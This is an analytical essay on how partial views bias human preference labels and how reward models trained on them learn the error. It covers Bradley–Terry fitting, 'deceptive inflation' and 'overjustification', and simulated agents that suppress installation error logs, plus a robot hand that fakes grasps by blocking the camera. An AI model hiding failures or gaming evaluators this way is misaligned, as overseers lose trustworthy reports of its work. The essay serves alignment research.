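# Rater Bias When Only Part of a Model's Output Is Shown, and What Reward Models Learn from It

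## Preference labels, partial views and implicit theories

Developers train language models partly on human comparisons. A rater gets two answers to the same prompt and records which one is better, and this record is called a preference label. Raters often see or read only part of each answer and judge the rest by their idea of what good answers are like. If most raters share the same wrong idea, their labels err in the same direction, and a model trained on those labels may learn the error.

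Suppose the prompt asks whether a tenant may stop paying rent while the boiler is broken. Both answers run to two pages, but the rater sees only the first two paragraphs of each (the visible part) and not the rest (the hidden part). One answer opens with a yes and a clear statement of the tenant's rights. The other opens with a warning that the matter depends on the lease and on local law, and is slow to reach an answer. The rater picks the confident answer. In the hidden part, the confident answer relies on a statute that parliament repealed years ago, while the hesitant one sets out the correct procedure. The rater's label applies to the whole of each answer, including the hidden part.

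### From a comparison to a score

One label is of little use by itself, so developers collect thousands and fit a reward model to them, which gives any answer a numerical score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied this method to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a task description of one or two sentences, then judged several hundred to several thousand pairs of short video clips. For each pair, they could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. They took three to five seconds on average. A preference put the label's whole weight on one clip, and a tie split the weight evenly. The researchers left out pairs that a contractor couldn't compare.

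To get from choices to scores, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write it out for text:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two answers, and $r$ is the score. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if $y$ scores one point higher, and 88% if $y$ scores two points higher.

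Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ so that these probabilities match the choices raters made. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, a sum over all labelled pairs:

$$L = -\sum \Big[\mu \log P(y \succ y' \mid x) + (1-\mu)\log P(y' \succ y \mid x)\Big]$$

The label $\mu$ is 1 if the rater chose $y$, 0 if the rater chose $y'$, and one half for a tie. A pair adds more to the loss when the reward model gave a lower probability to the rater's choice. If 80 of 100 raters choose the confident tenancy answer, the loss from their labels is lowest when that answer scores about 1.39 points more than the other (the natural logarithm of 80/20). If 8,000 of 10,000 raters choose it, the best difference is still about 1.39, but there is less uncertainty around it.

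The formula has no term for what the rater saw. The score $r(x,y)$ applies to the complete answer, but the raters chose after reading only two paragraphs, so their guesses about the remaining text are recorded as judgments of it. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the human responds at random. This accounts for slips, which favor either answer equally often, but not for a wrong guess that eighty people share.

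Developers then train the policy, the model that writes the answers, to get high scores. They do this by reinforcement learning, usually with a penalty for becoming too different from the original model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### Forms of partial view

A rater can miss part of an output for quite different reasons.

- The display cuts long answers off, or folds the rest behind a button.
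- The whole text is on the screen, but the rater skims it or stops early. How much annotators actually read is an empirical matter with its own records.
- The rater gets the final answer without the reasoning or the tool calls behind it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, point to ChatGPT, whose users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down without seeing the web pages the model retrieved. They also work through a smaller case, in which an assistant installs software and can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. A user who finds no error message cannot tell a failed installation from an untouched system.
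- The rater gets a summary or a few extracts. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, consider a contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers could check only at prohibitive cost. They also describe experiments in which two debaters argue before a judge about a text, and the judge may read only short verified quotes from it. There the experimenters hid the text on purpose, to imitate a judge who knows less than the system under judgement.
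- The rater watches a clip of a longer behaviour. The clips in the 2017 experiments lasted one to two seconds.

Christiano and colleagues used short clips largely to save raters' time. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs of behaviour, which they estimated took about ten times as much human time per comparison. The short clips had a drawback in at least one game. With human feedback, their system never learned to beat the first level of Qbert, and they suspected that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to evaluate.

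These situations also differ in what a researcher can know afterwards. If the display cut the answer off, the researcher knows exactly which words the rater could have seen, but if the rater skimmed, nobody knows which words the rater read unless someone recorded it. Sometimes the policy's own behaviour also affects what is visible, as with the redirected error messages.

The best-known early example is of that last sort and comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray about the same line of experiments. Evaluators were supposed to reward a simulated robot for grasping an object, but the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object instead. The evaluators saw a flat image with no reliable cue to depth, so they mistook this for a grasp. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to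 the scene, which made depth easy to estimate.

In this example, evaluators with a partial view drew a wrong inference, and training pushed the policy towards the error. The evidence is anecdotal, because OpenAI did not report how many evaluators misread how many clips. The error also came more from ambiguous vision than from mistaken beliefs about quality, and adding a few white lines to the screen was enough to fix it. Two pages of legal advice can't be fixed with a visual cue like that.

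### Where the idea of an implicit theory comes from

To judge the hidden part of the tenancy answers, a rater needs some belief about how openings and endings go together. Perhaps it is that people who know the law state it plainly. An implicit theory is a set of unstated beliefs of this kind, about which qualities accompany which, and the rater uses it to fill in what was not there to observe. (Lang and colleagues give such beliefs a formal shape, as a probability distribution over what may have happened given what the human observed.)

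The phrase comes from the study of how people judge personality. According to Simply Psychology's *Implicit Personality Theory*, Bruner and Tagiuri introduced the term "naive, implicit personality theory" in 1954, in the first major review of that research. Thorndike had already described the phenomenon in 1920, when he looked at eight raters who had scored aviation officers for both general merit and technical skill as flyers. Because flying is a specialised skill, he estimated that its true correlation with general officer ability could hardly exceed .40, or .25 after allowing for the raters' imperfect knowledge of both. The correlations in the ratings ran from .47 to .91, with an average of .67. He concluded that a "halo of general merit" had spread to the rating of the special skill, or vice versa, and psychologists still call this the halo effect. Thorndike's ceiling was an informed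 estimate, so the size of the exaggeration is uncertain, but all eight raters' correlations were above .40.

Researchers on job appraisal took up the idea after existing methods had disappointed them. *Methodological Contributions of Person Perception to Performance Appraisal* (Ilgen and Favero, 1983) describes frustration in the late 1970s, when appraisal systems still failed to give valid ratings. Many in the field had put their hopes in the behaviourally anchored rating scale, which explains each point with a description of concrete behaviour, but its advantage over other methods was smaller than its supporters had believed.

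Nathan and Alexander (1985), in *The Role of Inferential Accuracy in Performance Rating*, suggested that this happens because raters share implicit theories of performance. An anchor helps a supervisor who saw the relevant behaviour, but one who did not see it still has to give a rating, and will base it on a general idea of what good workers are like, however well the scale is worded. Nathan and Alexander also thought that focusing too much on observation would hold back attempts to make ratings more accurate, and that researchers should study the accuracy of raters' inferences instead.

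That seems slightly at odds with the robot hand case, where better observation solved the problem at once, but I don't think the two conflict. The robot's evaluators lacked a single cue, which the researchers could easily supply, whereas no supervisor can watch a whole year's work. Long model outputs seem closer to the second case.

How far the idea applies to annotators is an open question. Ilgen and Favero warned their colleagues that constructs borrowed from personality research were only reasonable hypotheses in job appraisal, and that intuitive similarity between the two problems was not a reason to accept them. The same warning applies to extending these constructs from employees to model outputs. Their objection that many experiments used "paper people", written descriptions in place of persons, has less force here because raters of language models do judge written text.

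### Why inference alone is no bias

A good opening may predict a good ending, and if it does, a rater who relies on it is using evidence rather than showing bias. In appraisal research, "true halo" is the degree to which qualities actually go together. Tallarigo (1988), in *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-Based Performance Evaluations*, defines ratings as systematically distorted if they follow the rater's prior notions of which qualities belong together more closely than they follow the real pattern among the people rated.

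By that definition, raters can hold an implicit theory and still rate accurately. In one study that Tallarigo reviews, Cooper found that the pattern of correlations in people's ratings of videotaped workers correlated .55 with people's beliefs about which aspects of performance are similar, and .89 with the pattern in scores that experts had established for the tapes. He suggested that some raters use their implicit theory as a shortcut that makes them more accurate. But his raters judged each tape immediately after watching it, when they had few gaps to fill in. Other researchers also objected that expert scores may contain the same distortions as everyone else's.

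Lang and colleagues show mathematically that feedback from partial observations contains no error on average in the limiting case where the human knows exactly which policy produced the behaviour and reasons ideally about how the environment works. Such a rater could give correct feedback without observing anything, by working out how well the policy performs. Lang and colleagues rightly call this case unrealistic, but it shows that a partial view does not by itself bias the labels.

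Two kinds of error therefore need separate names. One is information loss, meaning errors that no reasoning from the visible part could have avoided. Suppose the hidden part is sound in 70% of the answers that open confidently and in 60% of those that open hesitantly. A rater who knows these figures, and has nothing else to go on, picks the confident answer. If the two hidden parts are independent, this is the wrong choice in 18% of pairs (0.6 × 0.3), because the hidden part of the hesitant answer is sound and that of the confident answer is not.

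Now suppose raters believe that the figures are 90% and 40%. They see a gap of 50 percentage points where the real gap is 10, so the distortion is 40 points. If the answers differ only in the tone of their openings and each rater always picks the more promising one, the distortion changes no choice, since a well-informed rater would also pick the confident answer. It can change the choice when something else in the visible text favours the hesitant answer. Suppose the hesitant answer cites a useful source in its first paragraph, and the rater counts that as worth 20 points. A rater who believed the correct figures would pick the hesitant answer, but one who believes the distorted figures picks the confident one. If raters instead choose with the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, the distortion has an effect even when the answers differ only in tone, because the exaggerated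 gap raises the share of raters who pick the confident answer, which increases the fitted difference in scores.

Information loss and distortion also have different remedies. Showing raters more of each answer reduces information loss and limits the scope for distortion, while teaching them the true figures would reduce only the distortion.

### Three claims, three kinds of evidence

The worry about reward models depends on three claims:

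1. Raters infer what they did not see.
2. Their inferences are wrong in a shared direction.
3. The reward model learns the error from their labels.

Preference labels cannot show that raters infer anything about the part of an answer they don't see. A rater who chose the confident answer would produce the same label whether they guessed that the rest was good or compared the visible paragraphs without thinking about the rest. To distinguish these cases, a researcher has to ask people directly about qualities that the visible part does not settle, and test whether changing the visible part changes their answers.

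Showing that the inferences are wrong requires knowing what the hidden part contains. Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are wrong, because people who share a correct belief also agree. In the experiment in *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, the experimenters knew the true correlation between two traits because they had assigned the traits to fictitious people, making the correlation positive, zero or negative. Fifty participants then rated those people. Their assumptions about which traits go together shifted both immediate and delayed ratings by a roughly constant amount, whatever the true correlation was. This is good evidence that such beliefs can mislead. But the experimenters gave participants the traits, so the experiment tested how beliefs distort information people received, and inference about information they never had may work differently.

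Psychologists have also disputed how much of the overlap between beliefs and ratings should count as error. Shweder and D'Andrade argued that ratings from memory reflect the meanings of trait words more than how people actually behave. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, replied that observing and recalling behaviour logically involve meaning. If so, a match between ratings and beliefs proves little until someone compares both with the behaviour.

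The shared direction matters because collecting more labels doesn't remove a shift that most raters have in common. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that more labels do average out errors that are independent and centred on the true preference. They were writing about raters under stress and offer a hypothesis without data, but the same arithmetic applies to an implicit theory that raters share.

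A reward model does not exactly reproduce its raters' preferences, so what it learned needs to be tested separately. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) constructed pairs of answers that isolate one suspect feature at a time, then compared people's choices with those of models trained on preferences. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Training may therefore weaken or strengthen a distortion in the labels.

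A reward model can also develop a preference without any error by the raters. Shah and colleagues discuss reward models' well-documented preference for long answers. Raters may favour longer answers as a rule when they cannot or do not care to check the content. Or they may rightly reward informative answers, and the reward model may learn to favour length because informative answers tend to be long. To separate these explanations, a researcher needs the raters' judgements of answers that differ in length but not in content, and the reward model's scores for the same answers.

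## What theory predicts for the labels and for the reward model

A theory can predict what a reward model learns from labels based on a partial view only if it specifies how raters choose based on what they saw. Lang and colleagues do this for agents that act over many steps, and their model can be applied to written answers with little change.

### From a belief to a choice

In the original model, the rater judges a sequence of states, meaning everything that happened while the agent worked. For a written answer, the sequence is the complete text, $s$. The rater sees only part of it, the observation $o$. Each complete text has a return, $G(s)$, which is its true value: the sum of everything in it that the rater cares about.

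The rater doesn't know $s$, and so holds a belief $B(s \mid o)$, a probability for each complete text that could lie behind the visible part. The probabilities have to sum to 1, but they need not be accurate or follow from any evidence, so a mistaken implicit theory fits into the model as easily as a correct one. For all visible parts together, the belief is a matrix $\mathbf{B}$ with one row for each visible part and one column for each complete text. Multiplying it by the true values gives the value that the rater expects:

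$$(\mathbf{B}G)(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

Suppose raters believe that the hidden part is sound in 90% of confident answers and 40% of hesitant ones, when the real figures are 70% and 60%. A sound hidden part is worth 2 points, an unsound one is worth nothing, and the openings have no value of their own. These raters expect 1.8 points from the confident answer and 0.8 from the hesitant one. Raters who knew the real figures would expect 1.4 and 1.2.

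The choice then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with expected values in place of true ones:

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\Big(\beta\big[(\mathbf{B}G)(o) - (\mathbf{B}G)(o')\big]\Big)$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably raters pick the option they expect to be better. This kind of noisy choice is called Boltzmann-rational. With $\beta = 1$, about 73% of the misinformed raters choose the confident answer, compared with 55% of the well-informed ones.

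Lang and colleagues then define the observation return function, which gives each complete text the value it appears to have. If the visible part $O(s)$ depends only on the text, this is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = (\mathbf{B}G)\big(O(s)\big)$$

Any two answers with the same first two paragraphs have the same $G_{\text{obs}}$, whatever comes later. The confident tenancy answer with the repealed statute gets 1.8 points, although its true value is 0.

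### What unlimited comparisons would teach

Ordinary training assumes that raters saw everything. It takes the share of raters who chose $s$ over $s'$ and works backwards to a difference in scores:

$$\tilde G(s) - \tilde G(s') = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P(s \succ s')}{P(s' \succ s)} = G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s')$$

If $s'$ is a fixed reference answer, every other answer's score equals its $G_{\text{obs}}$ plus a constant, which doesn't affect which policy scores best. This is the reasoning behind Proposition 4.1 of Lang and colleagues. With unlimited comparisons, the policy with the best learned scores maximises $J_{\text{obs}}$, the average of $G_{\text{obs}}$ over its outputs, but developers wanted it to maximise $J$, the average of $G$. More labels make the estimate of $J_{\text{obs}}$ more precise, but it is still the wrong quantity. The same holds for direct preference optimisation,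 which trains the policy on the labels without a separate reward model.

The proposition requires deterministic observations, meaning that the same text always yields the same visible part. A display that cuts answers off at a fixed length meets this requirement, but skimming does not, because two raters may read different passages of the same answer. Suppose half the raters read passages that make the first answer look 3 points better, and the other half read passages that make it look 1 point worse. The average apparent difference is 1 point. But the two groups choose the first answer with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27, which average 0.61, and a reward model fitted to that share gives a difference of only 0.45 points. The skimmers' labels still reflect how the answers looked, but ordinary training does not recover the average impression from them.

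### Two ways for a trained policy to go wrong

For any single answer, the raters' expectation can be too high or too low. Lang and colleagues call the first gap the overestimation error and the second the underestimation error:

$$E^+(s) = \max\big(0,\, G_{\text{obs}}(s) - G(s)\big), \qquad E^-(s) = \max\big(0,\, G(s) - G_{\text{obs}}(s)\big)$$

For any one answer at least one of the two is zero, so $E^+ - E^-$ always equals $G_{\text{obs}} - G$. Averaged over a policy's outputs, this becomes

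$$\bar E^+(\pi) - \bar E^-(\pi) = J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) - J(\pi)$$

The proof of Theorem 4.5 compares the truly best policy with the one that ordinary training selects, assuming that neither is optimal by the other's standard. The trained policy then looks better than the truly best policy but is worse, so the right-hand side is larger for it. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. At least one of these two types of failure must therefore occur.

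A policy shows *deceptive inflation* when it looks better to raters than the best policy does and they overestimate it more than they overestimate the best policy. A policy that writes confident openings followed by unchecked legal claims would qualify. The word "deceptive" does not imply intent.

In *overjustification*, raters underestimate the policy less than they would underestimate the best policy, but its true value is lower because it gives up something of value to make its merits visible. The paper's analogy is a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser. The student could report last week's work in fifteen minutes and then discuss next steps, but uses the whole hour on the report. A model answering a tenant's question could do the same by filling the first two paragraphs with citations, leaving the tenant to search for what to do.

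Neither error by itself shows that training chose badly. Suppose the best available answer is worth 10 points, but its visible part is identical to that of a disastrous answer worth −100, and raters think the two equally likely. They expect −45. A mediocre answer worth 5 points shares its visible part with one worth 4, so raters expect 4.5 and training can favour it. Raters underestimate the answer that wins, and it is still the wrong one. (The numbers are illustrative, but Lang and colleagues construct a case of this form, along with others in which the optimal choice looks better than it is.)

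When raters know the policy and reason ideally, $J_{\text{obs}} = J$, so by the identity their average overestimation equals their average underestimation, but neither has to be zero. For example, a rater who knows that 70% of the policy's confident answers are sound expects 1.4 points from each. She underestimates the sound ones by 0.6 and overestimates the unsound ones by 1.4, and each error averages 0.42 over all confident answers.

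Even a perfectly calibrated rater's labels can become distorted when the policy later changes, so her knowledge has to keep up with it. Suppose developers fit a reward model to her labels and then train the policy with it. The policy starts to open its answers confidently whether or not the law supports them, and the share of sound hidden parts falls to 50%. A confident answer is now worth 1 point on average, but the reward model still gives it 1.4.

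### Experiments with a simulated rater

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on two small tasks in which an agent installs software and the rater sees only the log. In one task, the agent first installs graphics drivers and then may try to install CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for running computations on graphics cards. The return is 11 if both installations succeed, 1 if the agent stops after the drivers, −4 if CUDA fails and the log shows the error, and −5 if CUDA fails and the agent suppressed the error message.

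If CUDA succeeds half the time, the best policy is to try it with normal logging, which returns 3.5 on average, compared with 3 when errors are suppressed. But a log that doesn't mention CUDA may mean a hidden failure or no attempt. If the rater thinks both equally likely, she values a hidden failure at −2 instead of −5, so suppressing errors appears to return 4.5 and ordinary training selects it. More generally, training selects suppression when the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure is below $5/(5+r)$, where $r$ is the extra penalty for hiding it. With $r = 1$, that probability would have to exceed 83% for training to select normal logging.

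A suspicious rater can also lead training to the wrong policy. If CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers. But a rater who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure values stopping at −4.4. An attempt with normal logging appears to return −2.5, its true average, so training selects an installation that will probably fail, because its log shows the outcome. Whenever the chance of success is below one third, no level of suspicion leads ordinary training to the best policy, because an attempt with suppressed errors always appears better than stopping. It looks the same as stopping if it fails and much better if it succeeds.

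The second task is to install Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default log for NumPy records only errors, so an empty log can mean that the installation succeeded or that the agent never tried. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the rater would rather not have it.

The table covers the four settings the researchers trained on and two kinds of training. Ordinary training assumes the rater saw everything, while the other kind builds the rater's actual belief into the loss function. The return lost is the average shortfall against the best policy, calculated from the paper's formulas.

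| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary training selects | Return lost | Training with the belief built in selects | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | install, errors suppressed | 0.5 | install, errors suppressed | 0.5 |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | install, normal log | 3.5 | stop after the drivers | 0 |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% silent success | skip NumPy | 2 | install, default log | 0 |
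| NumPy, 50% | 10% silent success | install, long log | 0.5 | install, default log | 0 |

The experiments used a simulated rater instead of people. The researchers calculated its exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible episodes, fitted the reward model to them by logistic regression, and computed the policy that the reward model scored highest. All ten runs of each setting gave the same policy. The researchers also varied the rater's belief and the penalties under ordinary training. The policy switched where the theory predicted in every CUDA setting and all but four NumPy settings.

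This simulation is a good check on the algebra, and it shows that a standard fitting procedure finds the predicted solutions. It can't show that people choose this way, because the simulated rater followed the formula by design.

### One wrong belief and many raters

In an illustrative case, the visible parts of two answers are worth 1 point each. Raters expect the hidden part to be worth 2 points in the first answer and 1 in the second, but the real values are 0.5 and 1.5.

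| | Visible part | Hidden part, as raters expect it | Expected total | Hidden part, in fact | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Second answer | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Raters believe the first answer is 1 point better, but it is actually 1 point worse. With $\beta = 1$, a single rater picks it with probability 0.73. If she had read both answers in full, the probability would have been 0.27.

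A majority vote picks the better answer less often than a single rater does, because voting removes most of the noise, and only noise sometimes led raters to the better answer. If raters' random errors are independent, a majority of five picks the first answer with probability 0.88, and a majority of 25 does so with probability above 0.99.

To see why, write rater $i$'s estimate of the difference between two answers as

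$$\hat d_i = d + b + e_i$$

where $d$ is the true difference, $b$ is the error that all raters share, and $e_i$ is an individual error that averages zero. In the example $d = -1$ and $b = 2$. If the individual errors are independent with variance $\tau^2$, the mean of $n$ estimates has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\tau^2}{n}$$

With $\tau = 2$, that is 8 for one rater, 4.8 for five and 4.04 for a hundred. It never drops below 4, the square of the shared error. The raters are independent in the second term and identical in the first, and a statement that a project used "independent annotators" usually concerns only the second. (Partly shared errors also affect how many raters an experiment needs, a matter of study design.)

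A shared error doesn't always reverse the choice. If the second answer is one point better and raters overrate the first by half a point, they still think the second is half a point better, and adding raters makes the majority more likely to be right. But the reward model learns a gap of 0.5 instead of 1, which can matter later, when the policy has to trade that quality against another.

How developers combine the votes also affects the gap the reward model learns. In the original example, a reward model fitted to individual choices learns a gap of 1 point in favour of the first answer. If developers instead reduce each set of five votes to a single majority label, the model is fitted to a probability of 0.88, or a gap of 1.95 points. Majority voting would also enlarge correct differences, so it does not specifically favour errors, but here it increases the error from 2 points to almost 3.

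### When the reward model gets text that raters did not

A reward model normally takes the complete answer as input, even if raters saw only two paragraphs of it. It might therefore detect the repealed statute that they missed.

If raters saw only the visible parts of each answer, the hidden parts add no information about their choices once the visible parts are known. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible reward model minimizes cross-entropy loss by predicting the true share of raters who choose each answer. That share depends only on the visible parts, so the model ignores the hidden text. Proposition 4.1 describes this case, in which two answers with the same opening get the same score. The amount of credit the opening gets is still distorted.

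Real reward models are trained on limited data, and developers usually constrain them to keep them from fitting noise. A constrained model may partly reward hidden features that tend to accompany visible ones. This can happen, for example, in ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights.

Suppose each answer has one visible feature $v$, such as the confidence of its opening, and one hidden feature $h$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in the training data is 0.8. The raters' score depends on the visible feature alone, so the target is simply $v$. Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

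$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v - w_v v - w_h h)^2\big] + 0.2\,\big(w_v^2 + w_h^2\big)$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

$$1.2\,w_v + 0.8\,w_h = 1, \qquad 0.8\,w_v + 1.2\,w_h = 0.8$$

The solution is $w_v = 0.7$ and $w_h = 0.2$. The hidden feature gets a weight even though no rater responded to it. Because the penalty applies to squared weights, two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large one, and $h$ can replace part of $v$ in the prediction because the two are correlated. The lowest achievable sum of error and penalty is 0.167 with all the weight on the visible feature and 0.14 with the weight split between the two.

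Whether this helps depends on what the hidden feature is. If it is the soundness of the law in the later paragraphs, and sound answers tend to open confidently, the reward model accidentally gives some credit for soundness. If it is a confident tone that continues to the last page, the reward model also rewards that tone in text the raters never saw. The correlation in the training answers determines the sign of the hidden feature's weight, whatever raters believe about it. Suppose raters trust confident openings, but confidence and soundness have a correlation of −0.8 in the training data. The same calculation then gives soundness a weight of −0.2, so the reward model penalizes sound endings.

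More data weakens the effect. If the penalty's total size stays the same and the number of comparisons grows tenfold, the penalty per comparison falls to 0.02, and the weights become about 0.95 and 0.04. But more data helps only if the two features sometimes differ. If their correlation were exactly 1, the labels could not be used to distinguish the features, and ridge regression would split the weight equally however many comparisons there were.

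The ridge regression example shows that a model with a penalty can credit text that raters didn't see. Tests on trained reward models are needed to measure how strongly they do this, because neural network training favours some features over others in ways that a simple penalty doesn't capture.

### Correcting labels for what raters believed

If a trainer knew what raters believed about the hidden part, the trainer could treat each label as a judgement of the answer the raters imagined. In the tenancy example, let $t$ be the value that raters place on a confident tone and $q$ the value they place on a sound hidden part. They believe that 90% of confident answers and 40% of hesitant ones are sound, so they value a confident answer $t + 0.5q$ more than a hesitant one. Suppose this difference, estimated from the labels, is 1 point.

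The labels give only one equation in two unknowns, so they can't determine $t$ and $q$. They are consistent with raters who care only about soundness ($t = 0$, $q = 2$), only about tone ($t = 1$, $q = 0$), or who like bad law ($t = 2$, $q = -2$). A policy trained on the last interpretation would be rewarded for citing repealed statutes, even though the trainer had described the raters' beliefs perfectly.

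Theorem 5.2 of Lang and colleagues gives the general form of the problem. When the belief matrix $\mathbf{B}$ is known, the labels determine $\mathbf{B}G$ up to a constant, so they determine $G$ only up to that constant and any change that leaves $\mathbf{B}G$ the same. These changes form the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$. Lang and colleagues also assume that an episode's value is a sum of rewards for single states, much as the tenancy example assumes that tone and soundness add up, and this can rule out some of the changes. They call the set of remaining changes the ambiguity. The labels identify the true values, up to a constant, only if the ambiguity contains nothing but zero.

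This explains why building in the belief did not help in the first row of the experiments' table. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors. The labels therefore determine only an average value for the two kinds of success, and a reward function that gives an enormous reward to the kind with suppressed errors fits them as well as the true one. The second row had the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success there to luck. The NumPy task had no such ambiguity. Lang and colleagues also construct a case in which some of the reward functions that fit the labels lead to worse policies than ordinary training does, so correcting for beliefs is not automatically safer than leaving the labels alone.

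In the tenancy example, a few full-text comparisons would remove the ambiguity. If 88% of raters choose a sound, confident answer over an unsound, equally confident one when both are shown in full, then $q$ is about 2, which implies that $t$ is 0.

The trainer will also get the raters' beliefs slightly wrong. Theorem 5.4 bounds the resulting error for cases without ambiguity. If the assumed belief matrix differs from the real one by at most a small amount $\rho$, the error in the inferred values is at most $\rho$ times the size of $G$, times a factor that depends on the real belief matrix and can be large. In the tenancy example with tone worth nothing, the believed gap in soundness is 50 percentage points, and a trainer who takes it to be 55 infers $q = 1.82$ instead of 2. Now suppose raters believe that two kinds of opening signal soundness 55% and 50% of the time, and the gap in the labels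 is 0.1. A trainer who takes the believed gap to be 10 points instead of 5 infers $q = 1$, half the true value. The same five-point mistake causes a larger error in the second case because the raters' beliefs hardly distinguish the two openings.

### Beliefs about features

Nobody who reads two paragraphs of legal advice assigns a probability to every text that might follow. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace this with beliefs about features, such as how clear an answer is or how accurate. Each complete text $s$ has a real strength $\lambda_\omega(s)$ for every feature $\omega$. After seeing $o$, the rater believes that the strength is $\epsilon_\omega(o)$. A weight $R_\omega$ expresses how much the rater cares about the feature:

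$$G(s) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(s)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

This is closer to what psychologists mean by an implicit theory, because $\epsilon$ contains exactly the rater's assumptions about which qualities go with a confident opening. The weights are the same in both formulas, so the rater values the right qualities and is wrong only about what the answer contains. The framework also covers a rater who sees the whole answer but can't judge it, such as someone who reads a complete proof and can't tell whether it is correct.

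In one of their examples, an evaluator of computer code cares about four features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. She scores four pieces of code, missing a vulnerability in one and seeing none in the others. Her scores therefore contain no information about the weight she gives to vulnerabilities, and even a return function that rewards vulnerabilities fits her feedback perfectly. If the trainer adds a fifth piece of code whose vulnerability she notices, the ambiguity disappears. Her earlier mistake stays in the data but does no harm, as long as the trainer knows that she believed the code was safe.

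Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if it leaves no ambiguity. This holds if the strengths raters attribute to outputs, across all the material they see, can be combined linearly to give the real strengths of every possible output. For answers with hidden parts, raters must therefore sometimes form a definite view of each quality that matters, though they need not do so for every answer.

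The trainer doesn't necessarily need the raters' exact list of features either. A substitute model will do if it is complete and can reproduce every pair of true values and feedback that the real model allows. The researchers illustrate this with a simulated hand and button on a two-by-two grid, which the evaluator sees only from below. The feedback identifies the true values if the trainer assumes that the evaluator doesn't care about the scene's orientation, but not otherwise. For real systems, the researchers suggest that the internal features of large pretrained models might provide a suitable substitute, though they call this proposal preliminary. The paper is theoretical. Its main text assumes that raters can report their score as a number, and choices between pairs are covered only in an appendix, for a special case.

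### How well the assumptions hold

The theory assumes Boltzmann-rational choice, which treats raters as if they calculate expected values. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that people don't do this. They regard the assumption as optimistic and expect practical problems to be at least as bad as the theory predicts. The assumption does cover raters who never think about the hidden part, because they make the same choices as raters who believe that all hidden parts are equally good. But it excludes risk-averse raters. A rater who prefers a certain 2 points to an even chance of 4 or nothing avoids answers with unpredictable endings, and the trainer would mistake this for a belief that those answers are worse.

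A different choice rule would not in general fix ordinary training. Suppose a policy can answer the tenancy question in three ways. It can hesitate openly, write confidently without checking the law, or check the law first, which is best but produces a hesitant opening one time in ten. Raters cannot tell whether a confident answer was checked. If the scores favour confident openings, writing confidently without checking scores highest, because the opening is always confident. If they favour hesitant openings, always hesitating scores highest. Under any rule, checking can at most tie with the others, and only if both openings get exactly the same score. Lang and colleagues give an abstract version of this argument.

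The paper assumes a single evaluator with fixed values, and so one belief for all raters, on the grounds that companies give raters a common set of guidelines. Guidelines may well align what raters value, but raters can't learn from them what the hidden paragraphs contain. If raters' beliefs differ, the labels reflect a mix of them. In the example with the two answers, suppose 80% of raters hold the mistaken belief and 20% expect the true values. Then 64% of choices go to the first answer, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.57 in its favour, instead of the gap of 1 it would learn if all raters were mistaken. The minority reduces the error but doesn't reverse it. If mistaken beliefs pointed in both directions equally often and equally strongly, they would cancel out in this pair. The error in the labels therefore depends on how widely raters share the mistaken belief, which can only be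 established with evidence about people.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the trainer knows the raters' beliefs, because the labels don't reveal them. A 1-point gap could come from raters who value soundness and expect it from confident writers, or from raters who just like confidence. Lang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people's values and their way of choosing can't be learned together without further assumptions. The trainer has to learn the beliefs another way, most obviously by asking raters directly.

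The paper mentions two ways around the problem. Raters could question the policy about what they cannot observe, but someone would have to ensure that its answers are true. Or developers could combine many cheap labels from partial views with a smaller number from full views. In the tenancy example, one kind of full-view comparison was enough because only two quantities were unknown. Real answers have many more qualities, and any quality that raters never judge directly can leave a separate ambiguity.

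## Studies of people rating performances they know only in part

Most of the evidence on what raters assume about things they haven't seen comes from universities and workplaces, where students rate teachers and managers rate staff after seeing only part of their work. Some researchers compared raters' beliefs with their ratings. Others withheld information or planted a false cue, which provides better evidence that a belief caused a rating.

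### When ratings and beliefs have the same structure

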